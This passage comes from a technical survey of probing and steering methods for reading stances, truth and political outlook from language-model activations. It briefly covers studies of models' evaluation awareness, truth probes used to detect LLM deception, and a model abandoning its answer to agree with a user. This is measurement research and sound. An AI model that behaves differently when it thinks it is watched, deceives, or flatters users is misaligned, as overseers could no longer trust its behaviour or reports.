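Another check is to compare the probe with a bag-of-words baseline, a classifier that learns from how often each word occurs in a text and never sees an activation. Researchers often compare the two by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a baseline that counted words and word pairs reached 0.981 at detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model break its rules, while probes on two models reached only 0.932 and 0.669. For sentiment, the baseline reached 0.834 and the probes 0.966 and 0.972, since phrases such as "not bad" don't mean what their separate words suggest.

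If a word-count baseline matches the probe, the dataset provides no evidence that the model computes anything beyond vocabulary, although it may do so. If the probe does much better, word counts can't explain its success, but word order, layout or style still might. The baseline should use only the features the researcher wants to rule out. Because the activations depend entirely on the text, a sufficiently powerful text classifier could match any probe, including one that had found the stance.

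Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this comparison into a scale. The "floor" is the score that simple features of the text achieve, and the "ceiling" is the best score that the whole text allows. The probe's result is then

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg compared published probes for truth with a baseline that used short sequences of characters and words. After training on comparisons between numbers, the baseline scored 0.49 on Spanish–English translations and the probes scored 0.97. Since the maximum score is 1, the probes achieved (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.94 of the possible improvement over the baseline, so the wording accounts for almost none of their success. Published probes for a chatbot user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status improved much less on the text baseline, scoring between 0.94 and 0.98 when the baseline scored between 0.92 and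 0.98. Those conversations were role-plays written to reveal the attributes, so the scores don't show whether the model represents them. Essays written on instruction to sound utilitarian would have the same problem.

Control tasks address an older concern, that a probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They also assigned each word a random part of speech and trained probes to predict that, which should be possible only by memorising the words. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a gap of 26.0 points that they called its selectivity. A small neural network probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its accuracy on the real task was weaker evidence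 about what ELMo encoded.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on such a task, although other tests indicated that this probe could learn little by itself. A more serious limitation for stances is that a random-label control does not rule out features that correlate with the stance. In the worked example, the probe has an accuracy of 90%, and a probe trained on random labels would score about 50% on new texts. The resulting selectivity of 40 points shows only that the model encodes something that correlates with the labels, which could be register.

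A better control preserves the labels' relationship to the suspected correlate but removes their relationship to anything else in the activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this control to test probes that predict whether an activation copied from a written chain of reasoning will help a model recover the correct answer. Activations from early in the chain help more often, so a probe could score well by recognising their position. The researchers shuffled the success labels among activations at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. The real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

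The equivalent for a stance is to shuffle the labels within each register. In the worked example, the shuffled labels still correlate with register at 0.8, so the control probe also reaches 90% and the apparent 40-point advantage disappears. If a gap remains, register is not the full explanation, but a researcher has to repeat the test for topic, source and anything else that might produce the same result.

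### One concept and 36 prompts

Many researchers obtain their contrasting texts or activations by writing two prompts, and the wording of those prompts can become part of the direction. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures how much this matters. The study covers evaluation awareness, with a smaller test on refusal of harmful requests. It does not cover philosophical or political stances, but it is relevant because it relies on the mean difference, as many studies of stances do.

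Noël wrote six prompts that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use. One test prompt tells the model that human supervisors are watching, and one ordinary-use prompt describes a private chat that nobody will review. Combining them gives 36 pairs, and Noël used the same task texts with every pair. Noël then computed a direction from each pair in ten models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters.

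When Noël split the tasks in half and used the same pair of prompts on both halves, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.37, well above what one would expect from random directions in such a large space, so the pairs had something in common. But the common part made up only 27.3% of the variance among the directions. The wording of the test prompt accounted for 39.9% and that of the ordinary-use prompt for 31.5%.

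Finding almost the same direction in two halves of a dataset is a popular check for whether a concept has a stable direction, but it is weak evidence when the halves share the same prompts. They did here, so the agreement mostly reflected the prompts' wording.

The wording of the prompts also changed whether evaluation awareness appeared to rise or fall with model size. Chaudhary and colleagues had reported that it rises, while Manek had found that it falls. On four Qwen2.5 models, Noël found a positive correlation with size for 21 pairs of prompts and a negative one for 15, ranging from −0.99 to +0.94. In one case, replacing only the ordinary-use prompt changed the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Each correlation rests on only four models, but they were not just noise, since the trends for individual pairs were similar on separate halves of the test items.

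Noël estimated how reliably a score ranks the models, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one pair of prompts, the reliability was 0.018. Unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompts would raise it to 0.541. Details that published methods leave out, such as which tokens to average over, also had a large effect.

In the set of 400 test items, the test prompts also differed so much on the surface from the ordinary ones that almost any direction could partly separate them. A bag-of-words classifier told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.993, and it did equally well on the refusal dataset. To measure this effect, Noël took a published set of 204 contrasting pairs and randomly reversed some of the differences before averaging them. The resulting directions had no consistent meaning, yet they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. One reason is that the usual score is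 the best result from any layer, which gives even a meaningless direction many chances to score well.

The study is limited because its main estimates come from only four models in one family, and because Noël designed the 36 pairs instead of sampling them from prompts that researchers use. When Noël repeated the experiment on two other families, the choice of prompt again mattered more than the model, but the model accounted for 3.2% of the variance in one of them and 13.1% in the other, compared with 0.8% in the original family. Chaudhary and colleagues' published correlation with model size also held up, falling only from 0.600 to 0.561 after a correction for choosing the best layer. The study tests a way of measuring evaluation awareness, so it doesn't settle whether models represent that they are being evaluated.

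The sizes of these effects may be quite different for stances, but the problem is the same because there are many ways to ask for one stance, such as "You are a committed moral realist" and "You believe that some acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks". A researcher should use several wordings for each side, test on wordings not used in training, and report every result.

The prompt can also affect a probe's reading after the direction is fixed. In *Don't Ask* (2026), Martorell and Bianchi measured four mood-like states, such as sad versus happy, in eight models. Asking a model any question, even one about the length of its last reply, shifted the probe readings by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. Questionnaire and essay scores may therefore not be comparable, even along the same direction.

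### Properties that coincide with truth

Truth should be an easier target than a stance, since everyone can agree on the labels for simple statements. Even so, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found that truth probes could fail in a very basic way. They rebuilt a probe by Azaria and Mitchell, using activations from Meta's LLaMA 30B. It was a small neural network rather than a linear probe, trained on true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and chemical elements. On subjects left out of training, its accuracy ranged from 69% to 97%, depending on the subject and the layer.

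They then tested the probe on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Its accuracy was between 37% and 41% on negated scientific facts, which is worse than guessing, and between 43% and 56% on negated statements about companies. They added the original, un-negated versions of the test statements to the training set, along with negated statements from the other subject, but accuracy rose only to between 53% and 63%. Testing on held-out subjects had not revealed this problem because almost none of the training subjects contained negations.

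Levinstein and Herrmann also tested contrast-consistent search, a method by Burns and colleagues that needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a statement and its negation two scores that add up to about 1 and are far apart. A probe can meet both conditions by detecting truth or by detecting whether the word "not" is absent. In the last layer, the probe gave an average score of 0.968 to statements without a negation and 0.035 to those with one, and its accuracy at identifying truth was 55%.

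"Still No Lie Detector for Language Models" argues that the difficulty of identifying what a probe has found is more than technical. Researchers need statements they can label with confidence to train a truth probe, and such statements tend to share other properties. A probe that seems to find truth may have found "true and commonly believed", "true and easy to check online" or "accepted by scientists". Testing for logical consistency doesn't solve the problem. For any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P, plus the probability that it is false or lacks P, is 1, so "true and has P" passes the test just as truth does.

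The argument applies even more strongly to stances. Researchers can most confidently label essays whose writers name their position, use its standard vocabulary and cite its best-known defenders. A direction that represents any one of these features would classify those essays well, but it would fail on letters and policy memos that rely on a stance without naming it, where a probe would be most useful.

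Later research suggests that better training data can solve much of the negation problem. Bürger and colleagues proposed that activations contain a general truth direction g and a second direction q that reverses under negation. Let t be +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for ordinary statements and −1 for negated ones. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

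t·g + t·p·q

If the training set has no negations, the mean difference is 2g + 2q. A true negated statement contributes g − q. If g and q are perpendicular and q is longer than g, that statement gets a negative score, so the probe reverses true and false for negated statements. If the training set has equal numbers of ordinary and negated statements, q cancels and the mean difference is 2g, just as balancing the registers left 2u.

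*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found this reversal in layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe trained on ordinary statements about cities had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning it almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. The reversal disappeared in the middle layers, so it does not fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, which came from the last layers of an older model. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a direction to ordinary and negated statements together and reached an AUROC of 1.0 on both. On new statements in 15 fine-tuned versions of the model, the same direction had an AUROC between 0.94 and 1.00.

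A perfect score doesn't show that the model uses the information. Laubrock could read the truth of negated statements perfectly from six models that had not yet been trained as assistants, but one of them, Apertus, tended to favour "true" more for false statements than for true ones. Levinstein and Herrmann compare such cases to predicting share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong, which gives accurate predictions that are not the uncle's opinions.

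Truth probes have had mixed results beyond negation. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on claims about five cities, although a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that a truth probe on Llama 3.1 8B flagged 84% of lies but only 54% of statements that were misleading without being false. In the training data, the deceptive statements were also the false ones, and the probe was of limited use for detecting deception that didn't involve a false statement.

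A stance probe may fail on unfamiliar prose because of a weakness in the model, not because the probe found the wrong thing. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered statements with typos, unusual word order and translation, and trained new probes on the altered versions. True and false statements still became harder to separate as the wording became less like ordinary text, apparently because the model's own encoding had become less clear.

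A probe can also transfer poorly even when a general direction exists. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of truth in Llama 3.3 70B, including definitions, facts about fiction and simple ethical judgments. The probes transferred well from one kind to another, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 when the model abandoned its earlier answer to agree with a user. A probe trained on all the datasets together worked well on all of them. They conclude that a general truth direction exists and that training on a single dataset can fail to find it.

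Another explanation for the combined probe's success is that it adds together several directions that each work on one dataset. In a space of thousands of dimensions, such a sum may work on all of them. The same could happen with a probe for moral realism trained on slavery, promises and animal cruelty. To distinguish a general direction from such a sum, a researcher would have to train the probe on all the topics but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for every topic.

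## What can steering and its side effects show?

A probe can show that activations contain information about a stance, but not that the model uses it. If steering along a direction changes the model's answers, the later layers must be responding to something in the added vector.

A steering vector that changes a model's answers may mostly represent something other than the stance. In the previous section's example, the mean difference was 2u + 4.8v, where u was the direction for moral realism and v the direction for academic register. Scaling this vector to length 1 and adding it to an activation moves the activation 0.38 units towards realism and 0.92 units towards academic register. The model's moral judgments may well become more realist, even though most of the change is in register. To find out what the steering did, a researcher also has to examine outputs it wasn't meant to change.

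### Adding a direction at a chosen strength

Steering replaces an activation a with

a + αv

where v is the direction and α is the strength. A negative α pushes the opposite way. The researcher also chooses the layer and the tokens at which to add the direction.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effects of α in a simplified model and checks the predictions on eleven language models. For small α, the error in predicting ordinary text grows with α², because a well-trained model is already near its lowest error and a small push in either direction makes it slightly worse. As α increases, most words related to the concept become more likely and then less likely again, while a few words come to dominate the probabilities. At very large α, the output stops depending on the prompt. This happens because a transformer rescales its activations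 to a standard size before computing word probabilities, so when αv is much larger than the original activation a, almost nothing of the original remains after rescaling.

Strong steering often makes the concept's vocabulary the most likely output. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards mathematics at a strength of α = 200, the most likely next words included "algebra", "geometric" and "Pythagorean". Strong steering along a utilitarian direction might likewise produce "welfare" and "utility", and a grader looking for utilitarian content could count that as a success. A researcher should therefore test several strengths and give most weight to results from those at which the model still answers the question.

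The same α can also be a large push in one model and a tiny one in another. In the layers studied by Sadeghi and Becker, whose work is described next, activations had a length of about 10 in Llama 3.1 8B and about 40,000 in Gemma 3 12B. It is therefore safer to compare directions by how much they disturb the model than by α.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Steering with a probe's weights makes sense only if a direction that detects a concept well also changes it well. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this with a family of directions

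w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference, Σ is a matrix that records how much activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. The number λ sets how far the formula corrects for that variation. Take the mean difference (4, 3) from the first section, and suppose that activations within each class have a variance of 9 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation between the two. The formula then divides the 4 by 9 + λ and the 3 by 1 + λ:

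| λ | Direction before scaling | Cosine similarity to the mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.44, 3) | 0.71 |
| 5 | (0.29, 0.5) | 0.92 |
| Very large | Proportional to (4, 3) | 1 |

With λ = 0, the result is the linear discriminant from the previous section. As λ grows, the direction turns back towards the mean difference.

To compare the directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker gave each of them the same side-effect budget. They measured the side effect as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions without and with steering, averaged over 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

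K = average over sentences of Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) )

The sum is over every possible next token t, where p(t) is the token's probability without steering and q(t) is its probability with steering. If steering changes nothing, K is 0. If a model gave two tokens a probability of 50% each and steering changed these to 53% and 47%, K would be about 0.0018, which is close to the budgets in the study.

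Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Probing worked best when λ was close to the average variance within a class, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best when λ was about 10 to 316 times that variance, much closer to the mean difference. They then repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best range for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best range for probing, although the two ranges overlapped in four.

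For truthfulness, the direction with λ equal to the average variance changed the model's preference for true answers only 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did at the same K. We can explain much of this gap by assuming, as an approximation, that only the part of the push along the mean difference affects the answers. The directions that were best for probing had a cosine similarity of 0.25 to 0.46 to the mean difference, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as large along them, which was too little to make up for the angle.

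If steering along a stance probe's direction fails, that is only weak evidence that the model does not use the stance, so a researcher should also try steering with the difference between the mean activations for each stance. But this mean difference is more likely than a discriminant to pick up differences in register, so crossing stance with register matters even more for steering than for probing.

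The split between probing and steering persisted when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, but other results were less stable. For sentiment, an intermediate direction initially steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage disappeared in two of the three models when the texts were matched. The study covers few concepts, none of them a stance, and it measures changes in the relative probability of answers, which may be too small to change what the model writes. The budget also covers only neutral sentences, so two directions with the same K could disturb moral answers by very different amounts, and we cannot tell from K what else changed.

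### How reliably steering works

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) describes earlier work by Tan and colleagues, who found many behaviours that they could not steer at any layer or strength. Even when steering works on average, it can make results worse for a large portion of the examples, according to *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025). An average shift towards consequentialism could likewise come from large shifts on a few questions and small shifts away from it on the rest.

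Braun looked for what makes steering reliable in Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Each training example provides a difference between two activations, one with the behaviour and one without. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions and when the activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along the average difference. A researcher could check a stance in the same way by computing a difference for each topic. If the differences for taxation and animal welfare are nearly perpendicular, averaging them is unlikely to give a direction that works on both.

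Braun also built directions from seven kinds of prompt. These directions clearly differed but steered about equally well, so successful steering does not identify any one of them as the model's representation of the behaviour.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of methods. It tested 500 concepts on two Gemma 2 models, at two layers in each. For steering, another language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these grades, so a response that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. For detection, prompting means asking a language model whether the concept is present.

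| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained to do both | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the mean difference did but was almost useless for steering, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's result. A bag-of-words classifier also reached 0.914 at detection, so vocabulary was enough to detect most of these concepts. The sparse autoencoder, a network that learns without labels to break activations down into many features, scored low partly because the automatic descriptions of those features were poor, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A follow-up, *Steering LLMs?* (2026), concluded that sparse autoencoders can outperform the simple baselines.

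*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) combined eleven measures of side effects in two Gemma 2 models and found that side effects generally grew as steering became more effective. No activation method gave a consistently better trade-off than prompting, although some weak interventions improved the model on other measures.

### Side effects and the angles between directions

If directions overlap, some side effects of steering should be predictable from their geometry. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, by Kozlowski and Boutyline, is the source of the first section's result that off-target effects on word ratings are proportional to cosine similarity. They used 32 scales of word meaning, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, and built an axis for each from ten pairs of antonyms. They then asked Llama models with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters which end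 of a scale they associated more with a word such as "piano". While the model answered, they steered the word along a different axis, in both directions, by adding a vector a third as long as the activation. They changed only the word's own tokens, so the steering could not directly force "soft" or "hard" into the answer.

*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), an earlier study of the vectors with which Gemma 3 models represent words, found that steering a word along one axis can also shift it along others. For example, if the beautiful and soft axes point partly the same way, making "piano" more beautiful should also make it softer. These off-target effects averaged 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs of axes in the smallest model. They were much weaker in the larger model, but so were the intended effects, so the larger model was probably harder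 to steer rather than better at keeping the axes separate.

These side effects were systematic. The cosine similarities between axes matched the correlations between the scales on which 1,750 Americans rated words in a survey. Three dimensions captured more than 45% of the variance among the 32 axes in the small Llama model and more than 33% in the large one, compared with 9% if the axes had been perpendicular. Some side effects may therefore reflect a concept's ordinary associations.

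Angles between directions predict side effects much less well for behaviours that involve whole responses. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered three models towards behaviours such as concision and initiative and scored every response for 67 behaviours. Between 33 and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, typically 0.20 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale. Steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in these effects, and the best of several refined versions of it explained 23%.

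One reason is that cosine similarity is the same in both directions while side effects often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. Ong and colleagues made better forecasts by treating the two behaviours differently. They used a steering direction v for the first and a probe r for the second, and estimated from ordinary text how the layers in between transform a change in activation. If a matrix W approximates that transformation, the forecast is

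predicted side effect = (W·v)·r

This method correctly predicted whether the second behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78% of the cases where it forecast the largest effects. Always guessing the more common outcome was correct in 50 to 58% of those cases.

Kozlowski and Boutyline changed one word and measured a choice between two adjectives, so there was less room for later computation to alter the effect. A small angle between a stance direction and a register direction is a good reason to expect that steering along the stance direction will change the register, but the register can also change when the two directions are at right angles.

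Ong and colleagues also found that a single pattern, running from long, explanatory answers to terse ones, accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects. Since many unrelated directions make a model more or less talkative, a longer answer is weak evidence of which concept a direction represents. The side effects also don't always follow from the concept's name. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark formerly called SteeringControl, found that steering towards commonsense morality increased bias, when one would expect it to reduce it.

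### The implication test

The "intervention" meaning of linear representation requires steering to leave other concepts unchanged. That is reasonable for language and gender, but wrong for a stance. Someone who becomes a consequentialist, believing that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong, should also change their mind about promises, punishment and charity. If steering changed only how often a model called itself a consequentialist, the direction would probably represent the label rather than the stance.

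A better test is whether the off-target effects match what the stance implies. A researcher could build a consequentialism direction from essays on taxation, climate policy and farming, written in a crossed design, and then steer the model while it answers questions about other subjects that do not name the theory. The essays and the questions have to use the same version of consequentialism. The simplest version judges each act by its results and counts everyone's welfare equally. Rule consequentialists judge acts by rules that have good results overall, and many of them would reject the transplant below.

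The questions should also distinguish the theory from simpler changes that produce some of the same answers. In this table, each entry is the expected change when the researcher steers harder:

| Question | Consequentialism | Callousness | Readiness to say yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| May a surgeon secretly kill one patient to give organs to five others? | More "yes" | More "yes" | More "yes" |
| May a surgeon secretly kill five patients to give organs to one other? | No change | More "yes" | More "yes" |
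| Must you keep a promise if breaking it would do slightly more good overall? | More "no" | More "no" | More "yes" |
| Must rich people give up luxuries to save strangers far away? | More "yes" | More "no" | More "yes" |
| Is Sydney the capital of Australia? | No change | No change | More "yes" |

The answer to the first question alone can't distinguish the three explanations. Reversing the numbers in the second question shows whether the model is responding to the outcome or has just become more willing to approve of killing. The question about distant strangers helps separate consequentialism from callousness, because consequentialism makes the model's answer more demanding and callousness makes it less so.

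A researcher who steers a model towards consequentialism should also measure changes that the theory does not imply, such as a colder tone, longer answers, more mentions of Jeremy Bentham or Peter Singer, or a general readiness to agree. If these side effects are large and the verdicts hardly change, or if the verdicts change only on subjects the essays covered, the direction probably represents a set of correlates rather than the stance itself. If the verdicts change in the expected pattern on new subjects and the side effects are small, the evidence favours a stance. If the verdicts change on promises but not on charity, that would suggest the model has separate directions for parts of the theory.

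Most results will be mixed, because consequentialists tend to write in a certain way and a model will have learned that. Comparing the stance direction with a register direction, built from texts that differ in register but not in stance, helps separate the two effects. If, at the same K, the stance direction made the model 20 percentage points more likely to approve of the transplant and the register direction made it 15 points more likely, stance would explain only the remaining 5 points.

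The researcher should also ask the same questions after instructing the model to reason as a consequentialist instead of steering it. If the instruction produces the expected pattern and steering does not, the model can work out the theory's implications but the direction does not trigger that reasoning. If neither produces it, the questions may be poor or the model may not be able to apply the theory well enough for the test to work. If steering produces the pattern, the direction affects how the model applies the theory to new cases, though the model could still be imitating a consequentialist rather than changing the view it expresses by default.

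### Kantian and utilitarian directions

Xu and Sun (2026) came close to running this test in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. They gave moral dilemmas to three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with an instruction to apply Kantian ethics, an instruction to apply utilitarianism, or a neutral instruction. They built a direction for each theory from the difference between the model's activations under that theory's instruction and under the neutral one, then used it to steer the model on eight new dilemmas. Another language model scored how far each response applied each theory, from 0 to 1.

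Written instructions separated the theories clearly. They raised the score for the theory they named and lowered the other, and the two changes differed by between three quarters of a point and a full point. The steering directions moved both scores in much the same way. Xu and Sun had set 1/12 of a point in advance as the smallest useful difference, and none of the 18 combinations of model, method and positive strength in the main experiment reached it. At the highest strength, the Kantian and utilitarian directions produced identical responses in between a twentieth and a third of cases.

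The geometry explains why. Any two directions can be written as a shared part s plus or minus a distinctive part d:

Kantian direction = s + d

utilitarian direction = s − d

Here d made up only 5 to 8% of each direction's squared length, so the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.84 to 0.90. The part they shared resembled the direction for an instruction to apply some ethical framework without naming one. Comparing a theory with no theory had mostly captured the request to use any theory at all.

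Subtracting one direction from the other removes their shared part, s, and leaves 2d, twice the part that distinguishes them, just as balancing the texts removed register. At its natural size, the direction that separates the two theories had about a tenth of the effect of a written instruction, no more than a random direction had. At higher strengths, it reached between a quarter and four tenths of the instruction's effect before the quality of the text declined too far. The same method separated an optimistic tone from a pessimistic one. Tone therefore seems easier to steer than moral theory, which is a problem when the two are correlated in a dataset.

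The models could still have a direction for utilitarianism despite these results. Xu and Sun mostly steered at one layer and built their directions from instructions, not from essays on varied topics. They also scored the reasons in each response but not its verdict, so they could have missed changes like those in the table. Scores from a second grading model led to the same overall conclusions but agreed only weakly with the first model's scores for how Kantian the responses were.

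### Ruling out other effects of the push

A direction for a rival theory is a stricter control than a random direction, but a researcher needs both. Xu and Sun found that random directions lowered the utilitarian score more than the Kantian score in all three models, so general disruption can look like a change of moral theory. Sadeghi and Becker found that answers a model is unsure of are especially easy to change. Steering towards "I don't know" made models drop between 18 and 44% of their uncertain wrong answers but only 2 to 5% of their confident ones. Random directions with the same K affected fewer answers, but with stronger steering they also changed many more uncertain answers than confident ones. Models are often unsure about hard moral questions, so a researcher should test many random directions with the same K as the stance direction.

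Another check is to subtract the direction as well as add it. If adding it makes the model more likely to approve of the transplant, subtracting it should make the model less likely to approve. If both increase approval, the cause is more likely to be disruption. Subtracting a consequentialist direction won't necessarily produce Kantian answers, however, because consequentialism has no single opposite.

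The question about Sydney in the table is based on a control from Anthropic. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) told Claude models that researchers could inject "thoughts" into their activations, then added directions for words such as "dust" and "poetry" and asked whether the models detected anything. At the best layer and steering strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials. It reported none in 100 trials without steering.

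To test whether steering simply made the model more likely to answer yes, Lindsey added the same directions while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. It did not answer yes more often, although its answers became incoherent at high strengths. Random directions had to be much stronger before the model reported anything, and it did so in only 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept directions worked about as well as the originals at a suitable strength, but the words the model then named followed no clear pattern. The model may therefore sometimes have detected a disturbance without identifying its content.

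If a direction is meant to represent a philosophical stance, the unrelated questions should include moral ones on which the rival theories agree, such as whether it is acceptable to torture an animal for fun. The direction might make the model more permissive about everything, and factual questions, such as whether Sydney is the capital of Australia, might not reveal this.

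## What have studies of political outlook found?

Researchers have studied political outlook more than any other broad outlook, partly because good labels exist for it. Legislators vote in public, and political scientists have turned their votes into scores, so a researcher doesn't have to decide which texts count as conservative. But in the US Congress, a member's outlook, party and vocabulary are very strongly correlated, so a direction that separates the members could track a coherent outlook, party identity (which side someone belongs to) or a mix of correlated features. To tell these apart, researchers have to test the probe on topics, registers and authors that were not in the training data.

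### Predicting legislators' votes

*Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models* (Kim, Evans and Schein, 2025) took its labels from DW-NOMINATE, which assigns each member of Congress a position based on their votes. The method places members who often vote together close to each other and adjusts the positions to reproduce the voting record as well as possible. The main dimension runs from −1, the most liberal, to 1, the most conservative. One number can summarise votes on many issues because legislators' opinions show so much of what Converse called constraint.

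Kim and colleagues prompted three models with about seven billion parameters each to generate a statement by each of 552 politicians (the president and the members of Congress in 2019–2021). Each prompt ended with the first words of an answer, such as "In 2019, Susan Collins said that", and the researchers recorded the output of every attention head at that point. Attention heads are the components of a layer that gather information from earlier tokens, and Llama 2 7B has 1,024 of them. The researchers fitted a linear probe to each head's output for half the politicians and tested it on the other half.

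The measure of success was Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the probe puts the politicians in the same order as their scores and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Probes on the best attention heads reached 0.854 in Llama 2 7B, 0.846 in Mistral 7B and 0.861 in Vicuna 7B. Probes trained on shuffled scores reached only about 0.15, and non-linear probes were at most 0.011 better than linear ones.

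Much of this success could come from party alone. Suppose that half the members belong to each party and that every Republican's score is to the right of every Democrat's, which is close to the truth. Three quarters of the variance in the members' ranks is then between the parties. If a probe separates the parties perfectly, its correlation with the scores is

0.75 + 0.25w

where w is the average correlation within each party. A probe that ordered the members of each party at random would therefore still reach 0.75. The 0.854 for Llama 2 implies a w of about 0.42, so that head also carries some information about who is moderate and who is extreme. But a score consisting only of the party label would reach 0.87, because it makes no wrong guesses about the order within a party. Correlations calculated separately for Democrats and Republicans would be much better evidence of an outlook.

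Kim and colleagues then ran a harder test on news outlets. They named each of 400 outlets in a prompt and averaged the predictions of the 32 best heads, without retraining the probes. They compared the results with scores from Ad Fontes Media, which has politically balanced panels place outlets' articles on a scale from left to right. The correlations were 0.798 for Llama 2, 0.764 for Mistral and 0.720 for Vicuna, so the direction must cover more than party membership. However, the prompts differed only in the outlet's name, so the experiment tested the probes on new outlets but not across topics or registers. A model that had learned each outlet's political reputation would pass.

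Some essays suggest that the probes also respond to content. When Mistral wrote a balanced essay on abortion, a probe scored the passage about a woman's right to decide about her own body as liberal and the passage about ending a human life as conservative. Nobody had named a politician, but the passages used each side's own phrases, so the probe could have responded to the vocabulary.

### Names and other parliaments

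Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, tested how much of the signal comes from the name. In one condition, the prompt asked the model to reverse the letters of a politician's name, a task that has nothing to do with politics. Nourji also trained probes on 695 members of the European Parliament, using left–right scores that political scientists had derived from their votes by a similar method. The table shows the Spearman correlation for the best head:

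| Condition | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress, 2019–2021 | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| Three Congresses, 1999–2005 | 0.828–0.839 | 0.866–0.874 | 0.798–0.813 |
| Congress, reversing the letters of names | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament, 1999–2004 | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

The letter-reversal results are close to 0.75, which a probe could reach using only each member's party. The model seems to retrieve something like party when it processes the name, whatever the task. Asking the model for a political statement raised the results by between 0.08 and 0.20.

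The probes did well on members of Congress from the same years, so the age of the data alone does not explain the lower European results. Nourji suggests that the models' training data may have included less English text about European politicians, or that the European left–right dimension may not match the American one.

The heads that best predicted American scores also best predicted European scores. The two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.92, compared with 0.48 to 0.62 between either one and the ranking from the letter-reversal task. This suggests that the same heads process both kinds of politics, though they may not use the same direction for both. A head's output is a vector of about a hundred numbers, so the American and European directions within one head could be perpendicular.

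Kim and colleagues ran a more direct test by applying the American probes to politicians outside the United States. Across 411 parties, they found a correlation of 0.531. The correlation was above 0.84 in New Zealand, Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom but weak or negative in some other countries, although each country's figure rests on only a few parties. The direction therefore seems to represent left and right as people in English-speaking countries understand them.

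Both studies held out half the politicians but no topics or registers. Their results suggest a direction that represents the political identity of a named person or organisation and carries some information about how extreme they are.

### Steering essays, votes and questionnaires

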